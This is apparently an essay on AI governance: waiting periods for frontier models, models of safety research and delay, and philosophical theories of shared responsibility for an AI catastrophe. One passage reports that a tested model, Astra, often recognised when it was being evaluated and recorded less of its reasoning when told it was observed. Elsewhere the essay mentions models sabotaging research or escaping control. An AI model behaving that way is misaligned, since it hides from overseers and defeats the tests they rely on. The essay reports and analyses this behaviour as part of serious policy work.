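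Gans's assumption fits most everyday uses of AI. Nobody can find every way a chatbot might mislead patients without letting some patients use it, and a hospital can switch the chatbot off. His argument is much weaker for a model that might escape control, because people could discover the danger only through the disaster itself. Both papers are about adopting AI rather than training it, so neither directly addresses how quickly a company should build its next model.

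A regulator who doesn't know which kind of learning to expect might prefer a rule that adjusts to new information. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts in this way gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

### Limiting both danger and delay

In his own model, Li Gan assumes that the danger is real and asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how much safety research achieves. The first promise is to cap the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second is to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leader.

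A company in the model divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and safety research. Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about three months at the productivity he assumes, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 months.

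The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who can't exclude this possibility has to raise the ceiling or extend the deadline.

Gan also describes a workable policy in which the company spends the first year on safety alone, then develops its models as it otherwise would have, a year behind schedule. Because he assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, development now takes an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, and most of the rest can still be used for safety. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, but customers get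 no service for 30 months.

Better evidence on how productive safety research is would greatly reduce the customer value lost under the policy. A regulator who must allow for productivity as low as 69 per cent of Gan's figure has to give up 13 per cent of the value customers would get over five years. A regulator who knows that productivity is at least as high as Gan assumes needs only seven and a half months of safety work and gives up 4.1 per cent. Measuring what safety research achieves is therefore valuable even if the measurements don't make any model safer.

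The best time for a pause depends on whether lessons from today's models still apply to later ones. In Gan's main scenario they do, and a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, and safety research becomes three times as productive, it is better to start the pause after about nine months. That resembles Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause before release. But a late pause can't make up for a month in which the company has already exceeded the ceiling.

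Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumes that companies obey, that regulators can measure the monthly risk, and that the rival's progress is fixed. His most useful finding for a legislator is probably that a government cannot safely promise both a strict limit on danger and a short delay until it knows how quickly safety research works.

### Building the ability to decide

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate "instead of regulating or failing to regulate". They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that AI will eventually need some governance and that building competent institutions takes a long time. If they are right, a government should build its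 capacity now and avoid heavy rules until it knows which ones it needs.

Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, and secure channels for governments to share what they learn. They also want legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. Regulators could then revise thresholds such as 10^26 computing operations, which may stop capturing the most dangerous models as training methods change.

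Winter and Bullock say that such measures would place negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but doubtful for mandatory testing, which is also on their list and needs scarce experts. They go too far when they argue that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth its cost. RAND's forecasting report, by Sarma and colleagues, warns that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, with people directing and checking it.)

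Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set stricter conditions. A measure should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own development. It should not hold back the spread of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create an agency that somebody is likely to misuse. They aren't sure slowing AI would be worthwhile, but they think their preferred way to slow it will be impossible without preparation now.

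One example is technology for verifying what a rival is doing with its computers. The United States and China would need it for any agreement to limit AI research, and nobody can invent it during a crisis. *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed the open letter in favour of pacing, which asked governments to support developing the tools for a slowdown but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

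Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies adopt rough safety practices early and improve them by trying them out, much as they do with their products, because research on AI's risks could take decades to mature. He suggests that critics focus less on how well companies justify the first version and more on how often they revise it and whether they resolve the open questions. This is sensible as long as the revisions respond to evidence, since a company free to revise its practices can also drop one because it has become expensive.

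Emergency powers would let officials order a company to halt a training run or take a model offline within hours, so Congress would have less reason to ban potentially dangerous models in advance. But the powers are useful only if officials notice the danger in time, which requires the testers and reports that Winter and Bullock recommend. They would also be easy to abuse. A president could, for instance, use them to punish a company that had criticised him. If each order lapsed after a few weeks unless a court extended it, abuse would do less damage and the powers would still be useful.

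### Options that nobody uses

Collecting information can become a way to avoid deciding. A legislature can create an institute, read its reports for years and still have no rule when it needs one.

In the senator's example, she passes the rule whenever AI turns out to be dangerous and the window is still open. If Congress would do so only half the time, because of lobbying or deadlock, preparing costs 12 + 4.5q and waiting without preparing costs at least 11. Both are more than the 10 it costs to act now, even if the window never closes. People who distrust Congress therefore have a reason to want strict rules early, even if they agree with everyone else about the danger.

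Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make governments reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They admit that AI has already done many things that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, without any single achievement changing policy much. They still advise against automatic responses, because the right threshold is hard to specify years ahead and people will argue about what crossing it means.

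That is a fair objection to a ban that starts automatically, but it leaves Congress free to reconsider with no deadline. A law could instead require a vote within, say, 60 days of a warning sign, or let a temporary rule take effect unless Congress rejected it. A temporary rule based on the wrong sign would do limited harm, and doing nothing would no longer be the easiest course.

Audits can fail in a similar way. Zvi supports mandatory risk reports and outside testing, but he doubts they will have any "teeth" when a company is determined to get round them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another for its own use. A report keeps options open only if it gives officials accurate information and somebody has the authority to act on it.

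### Waiting periods for new models

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. To achieve this, his November essay proposes a waiting period for each significantly more capable model, initially 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use that model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which stops a chain reaction from running out of control.

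Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and few people worry about that. The waiting period is meant to keep companies away from full automation while still allowing this kind of ordinary work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. The article also cites, as a reason for concern, METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

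This is an attractive way to keep options open. The company loses nothing permanently, because it can use the model for research after the wait. Testers can look for problems before the model has influenced its successor. If they find that it sabotages research, for example, the company has to fix one model instead of several.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

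He also generously assumes that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves room for evasion. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that improved its models in small steps like these could claim that none was significant, even though together they added up to a large advance. Comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period would make this harder.

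Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days delay it by 84 days. He thinks even that is optimistic, since it assumes that AI makes no progress during the waits. Lifland's four weeks are for a different milestone, but his lower figure makes sense because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

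Häggström compares the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks we should stop the car, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do.

Lifland is less scathing. He calls the 14-day version "non-negligible" and useful practice, and he supports the longer one as a first step. But he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The waiting period makes most sense for people who think a few months of testing could reveal a lot. It mainly delays the problem if Lifland is right that aligning a superintelligence is many years away.

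### What happens during the wait

Gan separates two dangers in his model. One comes from having a dangerous AI system and grows with every month the system exists. The other comes from each advance to a stronger system and is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year. Slowing down therefore adds to the first danger without reducing the second, unless safety research makes progress in the extra time.

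One rule he tests makes researchers use the best model from some months earlier, which is close to a waiting period. He sets the lag at 21 months, long enough to delay development by about a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten other sets of assumptions, the effect of a lag adjusted to cause the same delay ranges from a 12-point increase in the probability to a 36-point decrease. An early pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers the probability in all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

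A lag of two or three months should have a much smaller effect in either direction. Still, Gan's results are a good reason to combine a waiting period with more safety research. Anthropic's exception for safety work helps because it lets the new model assist with that research from its first day.

The other worry is that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers, published ideas and sometimes stolen secrets, so they have less to learn from when American companies slow down. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the use of AI in research would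 shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

Amodei's rule restricts how companies use a new model in research but not when they release it. If an American company released its model on the first day of the waiting period, Chinese researchers could start using it to improve their own models while the company's researchers could not. Delaying the release would prevent this, and ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead or even widen it. But customers would also have to wait, including hospitals that might benefit.

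If we generously assume that advanced AI would end all deaths, a delay of three and a half to five months would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. A reduction that large seems achievable if the risk is anywhere near Christiano's estimates and the testers have the authority to act on what they find. It is much less likely if the risk is under 1 per cent, or if the model goes back into use on day 90 regardless of what they find.

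Amodei wants any government decision to block a model to follow a defined process, so that it isn't arbitrary or secret. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Brivael Le Pogam's complaint about unaccountable officials also applies here, since the agency could extend a company's wait without having to prove that its model was dangerous. If the senator adds a waiting period to her bill, she should specify what the testers must try to find out in those 90 days, and require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it asks for more time.

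## What makes someone responsible for a shared outcome

According to premise 5, identifiable people and institutions have the power to prevent a catastrophe from AI and are therefore responsible for the outcome. But even if they have that power, it might not follow that they are responsible. A billionaire could pay for a stranger's heart operation, but if he keeps his money and the stranger dies, few people would say he killed the stranger, though some would say he had a duty to pay. Whether he is responsible for the death depends partly on what "responsible" means.

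### A captain who lost his ship

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who gets drunk every night and loses his ship. Hart wanted to show that "responsible" has many meanings, several of which matter for AI.

In Hart's story, a drunk captain wrecked his ship. He was responsible for his passengers' safety before anything went wrong, because that was his role. He was also responsible for the wreck because he caused it, as a storm can be. He deserves blame because he was drunk. He may owe the families compensation, and so may the shipping company, even if it hired him in good faith. Hart's story has no first mate, but suppose a sober one had watched the captain drinking. The mate would have had a duty to prevent the wreck by taking the wheel, although he caused nothing and steering wasn't his job.

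Blame and compensation are forms of backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for what has already happened. The mate's duty is forward-looking, because it concerns an outcome he can still affect. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so premise 5 has to be about forward-looking responsibility. The Washington Post's editorial board resents the idea that all humanity shares responsibility for what a few corporations build, and it is right if "responsibility" means blame. But ordinary people could still have a duty to help prevent the harm.

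### What blame requires

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the usual conditions for holding an individual responsible for an outcome. The person's acts or omissions must be among its causes, and he must not have acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Most people would add that he must have had a reasonable alternative. We don't blame a captain if pirates force him at gunpoint to run his ship aground, because his alternative was to let them shoot him.

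Ignorance doesn't always excuse someone from responsibility for harm. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald hold people liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and avoided without great sacrifice. What people could have foreseen includes what they could have learned with reasonable effort. A company that avoids testing its model for dangerous abilities therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about them.

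A duty to prevent harm has different conditions, and compensation can require less than either.

| | Must the person have caused the harm? | Must the person have known? | Must the person have had a reasonable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Yes, by acting or failing to act | Yes, or have been able to find out | Yes |
| Compensation | Usually | Not under strict liability | Not under strict liability |
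| Duty to prevent | No | Enough to suspect a danger | Yes, alone or with others |

Someone who lacks knowledge or control may have a duty to acquire it. A government that can't test a frontier model may be to blame for never hiring anyone who could look for flaws, though not for missing a flaw that no outsider could have found. But nobody has a duty to prevent an unavoidable harm.

### Many hands

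Large organisations make blame harder to assign. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, for example, that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson rejects two common responses to the problem. The first is to blame whoever is in charge. He observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for other culprits often stops. The second is to blame only the organisation, which either makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all.

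He would describe the failure more narrowly. In 2010 an oil rig drilling for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps no individual caused the whole spill, but particular people neglected particular precautions. An executive can be responsible without foreseeing exactly which subordinate will cut a corner, because any competent manager knows that some will. With AI, it may be impossible to say who lost control of a model even when we can identify who approved a test with a route to the internet.

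Thompson concedes that after everyone has taken the blame for their own mistakes, the disaster may still be far worse than all those mistakes combined. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to find such shortfalls in responsibility. Settling this dispute matters less for preventing the next disaster than knowing what to change.

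The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. Thompson complains that it wrote sentences such as "information was not shared", so nobody could tell whose job needed changing. He recommends finding out who did what, then appointing named people to watch for weaknesses in the organisation and correct them. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more hands.

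His remedy should work well inside an AI company, which can put one person in charge of checking that every test is sealed. It is harder to apply to several rival companies, because no manager is in charge of all of them.

### Machines their makers can't predict

AI adds a difficulty that Thompson's officials did not face. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly be held responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning after people start using it.

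One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts its behaviour to the traffic in a tall building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since installation. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Machines that learn by trial and error must sometimes make errors, so even flawless programming wouldn't prevent such accidents. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

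The obvious reply is that somebody chose to sell the lift. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows that tigers attack people. Similarly, a developer who can't predict what its model will do knows this and releases it anyway. Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls that "a different point", but it seems to be the main point for frontier AI.

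The reply doesn't close the gap completely, because releasing an unpredictable machine is sometimes the right choice. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the doctors who installed it may have done nothing wrong, since the alternative was no diagnosis at all. The patient still needs help. A strict liability rule could make the manufacturer pay, or everyone could share the cost through insurance or taxes, as Matthias says societies already do with accidents that are nobody's fault. He chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because a victim can often get compensation even when nobody is to blame.

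### Five companies and one disaster

In an Indian Express column about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Sharma and Monalisa write that each company "can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible." A simplified case helps test whether the companies would be right to see themselves that way.

Suppose five companies are racing to build a system that will kill a million people, and all five have good reason to expect those deaths. They read one another's research and hire one another's staff, so all five will have contributed to the system. If any one company stops, that delays the system by two weeks. Any three of the companies could eventually build it, but no two could.

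Courts often begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. If the first company had stopped, the same people would have died a fortnight later, so it can say that it shortened each life by only two weeks. The other four can say the same. If the million victims would otherwise have lived for another 40 years, they lost 40 million years of life in total. Two weeks for each victim comes to about 38,000 years, so the five companies' shares add up to about 190,000 years, less than half of 1 per cent of the loss. On this test, nobody is responsible for the other 99.5 per cent, even though the five companies together caused all of it.

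That can't be right, as Barry and Macdonald explain with a simpler example. Ten people push a rock down a hill onto a car, though any five could have moved it. No single pusher made a difference, but all ten are liable for the damage to the car. Barry and Macdonald note that lawyers and legal theorists widely reject the idea that people can be liable for a harm only if it depended on their conduct.

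Some legal theorists prefer to ask whether a person's conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any one pusher can move the rock with four others, but those four can't move it without him, so he counts as a cause, and so does everybody else who pushed. Likewise, the first company counts as a cause because it could build the system with the second and third, which couldn't build it by themselves. The same applies to each of the others, so all five companies are causes of the whole disaster. A court could then hold them jointly and severally liable, which means a victim can claim the full amount from any one company, and that company has to recover the others' shares from them.

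If we use this test alone, we hold too many people responsible. The power station that supplies the data centre is also a necessary part of a sufficient set, but its engineers may never have heard of the system. They helped cause the deaths but are not to blame, because they had no reason to expect them. We could also excuse companies that deserve blame. If the five had worked in complete isolation and one had finished first, the other four would resemble a poisoner whose victim is shot before drinking the poison. They would not have caused the deaths, unless their competition made the winner hurry, but they would still deserve blame for trying to build the same system.

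Before the disaster, responsibility depends on who can prevent it. No company can do so alone, but any three can by stopping. It seems natural to say that the companies have a joint duty to stop, though philosophers disagree about whether a group can have duties if it has no way of making decisions. In practical terms, each company should stop if enough others will, and should meanwhile help to bring that about.

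A company can pledge to stop building an AI system if two others do the same. If three companies make this pledge and can check on one another, they all stop, the system is never built, and no company has to stop alone. If the others refuse, the company that made the pledge has lost almost nothing. So a company that blames competition for its conduct but won't make the pledge needs a better excuse. It may have one, since the companies might have no way to verify that the others have stopped, or antitrust law might forbid the agreement. In that case, it should ask the government for inspectors or a law.

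The example assumes that everyone knows what the system will do. Real companies disagree about the danger, and a company that reasonably thinks the danger is tiny deserves much less blame for continuing. But that belief has to come from an honest effort to find out, especially when it is so convenient for the company.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Each of the five companies can say its rivals will build the system anyway. In the example this is true except for the two weeks, but it leaves out how stopping might affect the others. If one company's decision to stop has even a 5 per cent chance of persuading two more, stopping saves 50,000 lives on average. Each company constantly reacts to its rivals, so it can't assume they will ignore what it does.

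If it is completely true that someone else would do the harm anyway, then one can't argue for refusing on the grounds that it would prevent the harm. But that doesn't make taking part acceptable. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have hired someone else. Each person owes it to us not to kill us, even if others are willing to.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is much stronger for a person whose own conduct is harmless. A caterer might refuse to sell lunch to an AI laboratory if that would slow the research, but the staff would just buy lunch elsewhere. The excuse is also stronger when the replacement would be worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more zealous man will get the job. Someone who looks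 only at results will tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignores how much it matters to George that the work violates his convictions.

Many safety-minded AI researchers are in George's position. A researcher who takes the job because her replacement would be more reckless should be able to name something she has done that the replacement would not have, such as delaying a release or reporting a failure. If she can't, she is doing the same work the replacement would have done, whatever her private opinions.

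Leaving may also achieve little. If a company has 1,000 researchers and replaces one with someone 90 per cent as productive, it loses 0.01 per cent of its research capacity. If 300 leave together, the company can't replace them quickly, because such people are scarce. So an employee who wants to slow a company down should usually try to organise her colleagues before she resigns, unless the work is so bad that she shouldn't do it even while organising.

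She also can't excuse herself by saying her contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered this in 1975 with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they worry about the harm they are doing, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go just as hungry as before.

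An investor's responsibility depends largely on whom he pays. Buying new shares gives the company money it can spend on chips, while buying old shares from another investor gives it nothing directly, and selling them passes ownership to someone else. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, asks whether shareholders who sell also get rid of their responsibility, but leaves the question open. Selling can't remove blame for having funded something reckless, and it may make the duty to prevent harm harder to fulfil, because the seller gives up his vote. A large fund should therefore try to change the company's conduct before it sells. Refusing to buy new shares puts more pressure on the company than selling old ones, provided other investors aren't already waiting to buy the new shares instead.

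### Young's alternative to blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility for harms that many people contribute to by behaving normally. In her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she describes Sandy, a single mother who works in a suburban shop. A developer buys Sandy's building, and she can't afford a flat near her job. She needs a car to commute from a cheaper flat, and buying the car uses up the money for her deposit. She may become homeless even though no landlord, estate agent or planner has broken a rule or wished her harm.

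*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) applies the same idea to sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who underpays his workers can say that competitors would undercut him if he paid more, and the exporter who pressures him is under pressure from the big brands. Young thinks that factory owners who break the law deserve punishment, but that punishing them leaves these pressures in place. She expects two more sweatshops to open if one closes.

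Young therefore adds what she calls the social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to a process that produces injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. They can do so only together, and having this responsibility doesn't mean they are to blame. She also avoids blame for a tactical reason, since people who feel accused tend to look for excuses or for somebody else to accuse.

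Parts of the AI race fit this description well. Most engineers, investors and customers are following ordinary rules, and many feel they have no choice. Young notes that one argument for labour laws is that a decent employer won't fear being undersold if every employer must meet the same standard. A careful AI company has the same reason to want a law that binds its rivals.

But Young stopped relying on blame because nobody can trace which of thousands of contributors caused which part of the harm. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their training runs leave records. Barry and Macdonald argue that she gave up on liability too soon even in the case of clothing, and their objection is stronger for AI. Her theory is more useful for assigning responsibility to the people around the companies than to the companies themselves.

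### Who should do what

Young offers four criteria for working out what a person's share of the responsibility requires. Power is how much the person can influence the process. Privilege is how much she benefits from it, since those who benefit can usually afford to change. Interest is her stake in changing it, which is often greatest for the victims. Collective ability is her access to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a church. Applying them to AI is a matter of judgement, but the results might look like this:

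| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Very high, since they decide what to build | Very high | Mixed, since they would lose revenue but also face the danger | Few enough to agree, but they are rivals |
| Officials | High over the rules, lower over the technology | Moderate | Mixed, since they answer to both voters and donors | Very high, because a legislature can bind everyone |
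| Funders | High before they pay, lower afterwards | High | Often low, because they profit from growth | Moderate, since large funds can vote together |
| Voters | Tiny alone, large together | Varies | High, since they bear risks that others choose | Moderate, through parties, unions and campaigns |

Developers have the largest share of the responsibility because they have the most power and gain the most. Officials have nearly as much, since a legislature can make all five companies stop at once, which the companies find very difficult to do themselves. An official can't fairly say that the companies should solve the problem themselves if the law prevents them from agreeing.

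Funders have the most influence just before they hand over the money, when they can insist on outside testing or better security. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls neglect of the danger "a moral choice we are making collectively, by inaction". He says he invests in AI companies, so by Young's criteria he bears more responsibility for that choice than most of his readers. Anyone could campaign for the independent scientific panel under the United Nations that his article proposes, but an investor can also set conditions on his next investment.

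Voters are the hardest group to advise. Risse (2011), reviewing Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, observes that John Rawls made citizens collectively responsible for keeping society's basic institutions fair, but did not explain how an individual should think about her part. Young does better, because she asks people to join others instead of worrying about the effect of one vote. A citizen might ask candidates where they stand on a testing law, or join an organisation that asks them.

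*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young blames voters too little. Americans re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war, and the article holds them culpable as a political collective for voting to continue the war. If a party won an election after campaigning to block AI safety rules, and a foreseeable disaster followed, its voters would deserve some blame too. They would deserve much less if AI had hardly come up in the campaign.

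Gunnemyr objects, more basically, that people can have a duty to fight an injustice they take no part in. His example is a group of outsiders who could greatly reduce child prostitution. They don't buy sex from children or profit from the trade, but they surely shouldn't ignore it. Similarly, a small country with no frontier AI company might be the only one that both Washington and Beijing trust to host negotiations. Gunnemyr suggests that responsibility comes instead from factors such as causing an injustice, benefiting from it and being able to correct it. If being able to correct an injustice can be enough to make someone responsible, premise 5 is easier to defend, but it also applies to many more people.

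### When everybody is responsible

One objection to sharing a responsibility among billions of people is that it binds no one, because each person can wait for the others to act. It is easy to agree that "we must all do something about AI" and then forget it.

Young replies that people can share a responsibility without sharing it equally. Power makes some people's share much larger, and finding one person guilty doesn't release the rest. People also have some freedom in how they carry out their share. Gunnemyr compares this to a parent's duty to make sure their children learn to swim. The parent can decide when and how the children learn, but can't decide that they never will.

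This answers the worry about equal shares but not the worry about people who do nothing. Young thought others could criticise them but should not blame them. In the foreword to Young's posthumous book, Martha Nussbaum objects that this lets them off too easily. She argues that someone who has a responsibility to act, and doesn't act in time, is guilty of having failed. Nussbaum seems right. A parent who never got his child swimming lessons can't say, after the child drowns at 15, that his duty was only forward-looking. Her objection seems especially strong for AI, where the chance to act may not come back.

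Thompson's advice about named individuals also helps, because people can't work out from a general duty to make AI safer what they should do next. But a committee chair who has promised a vote on a testing bill by June knows what she has to do, and so do her critics. People with less power can share the work of getting her to make and keep that promise.

### Jonas and people not yet born

People who will be born in the next century can do nothing to influence what we do, whereas Sandy can complain about her landlord and garment workers can organise. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made these future people central to a 1979 book. He thought traditional ethics dealt mostly with people close by, because human actions seldom reached much further. A medieval farmer could ruin his neighbour's field but not the climate. Jonas argued that modern technology gives us new duties because it lets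 us harm people far in the future.

Hans Jonas's central rule, as worded in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), is that the effects of our actions must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Genuine life includes autonomy and dignity, so the rule would forbid an AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless, as well as one that killed them.

Many duties depend on exchange, but future people can't do anything for us in return. Jonas's model for how power over people creates duties to them was a newborn baby, who can't repay anybody but whose helplessness is reason enough for those nearby to look after it. According to Philosophy World Democracy, he based the duty to future people on the claim that human beings ought to exist in every generation.

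Jonas's duty helps with a puzzle that Derek Parfit made famous. A major AI policy would change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Suppose we build AI recklessly and people in 2150 live miserably under its control. If we had been careful, different people would be alive instead, so those who suffer can't say that we made them worse off. Jonas's duty is to ensure that there are people and that they can live properly, so it doesn't depend on making any particular person worse off. Many people don't share his belief that humanity ought to exist, but they can still object to extinction because it would kill everyone alive now, and to a miserable future because it is bad for whoever lives in it.

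One objection to Jonas is that he demands too much. Almost everything we do affects later generations, and if their survival always came first, a poor country might have to give up new medicines to reduce risk slightly. Jonas can reply that he forbids us to gamble with humanity's existence, but does not require us to make our descendants as well off as possible. Most decisions can't end humanity, so the rule rarely applies. But it would apply to building a superintelligence, and there, like any absolute ban on risking ruin, it lacks a necessary threshold for how much risk is too much.

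Jonas also advised people to attend to the worst forecast before the hopeful ones. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, defends the role of fear in Jonas's thinking, arguing that we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake. That is a good reason to investigate frightening forecasts early. But choosing policies this way runs into Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, because people who dread losing control of AI and people who dread Chinese domination will demand opposite policies. Neither group can judge from its fear how likely its worst outcome is.

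The last objection is that the living have no mandate to decide for future generations. People in 2200 may be grateful for machines that we find alarming, or have their own ideas about what makes a human life genuine. They can't vote out an official who claims to speak for them. This should worry us especially in Jonas's case, because he thought a realistic picture of catastrophe might get people to tolerate the authority needed to prevent it. A government could use fear for future generations to justify almost any treatment of its current citizens.

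However, we can't avoid deciding for future people. A company that builds a superintelligence decides for them too, and has no better mandate to do so than a legislature that bans superintelligence. Whether or not future people would choose more wisely, the lack of a mandate is another reason to prefer decisions they can reverse, such as a ban.

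## What AI companies answer for

AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, decide whether to train and release them, and keep most of the money the models bring in. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it. A company that rich can afford precautions, so it can rarely claim it had no reasonable alternative.

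Even AI companies don't always know whether their models are safe. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity, reports that testers examined OpenAI's model Astra before its release and found that, about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If Astra does serious harm, OpenAI can't plead ignorance, because it knew how little the tests had established.

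### Why Amodei builds what he fears

In his November essay, Amodei explains why he works on a technology he considers dangerous. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks. He thinks the answer depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon, for instance, depends on what safeguards its developer has added and how well the developer has tested them.

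That is a reason to build AI carefully if you build it at all. To justify building it, Amodei also has to show that a careful company makes the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

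Zvi considers this a bad trade, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building if it no longer believed this. The third reason matters most, because if people can't build powerful AI safely, he would be racing authoritarian states to build something nobody could control. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Anthropic could make its promise to stop easier to test by stating in advance what evidence would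 make it do so.

Amodei says that the danger depends on developers' choices, so he would find it hard to blame a later disaster on bad luck. But he also gives governments part of the responsibility, and he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution".

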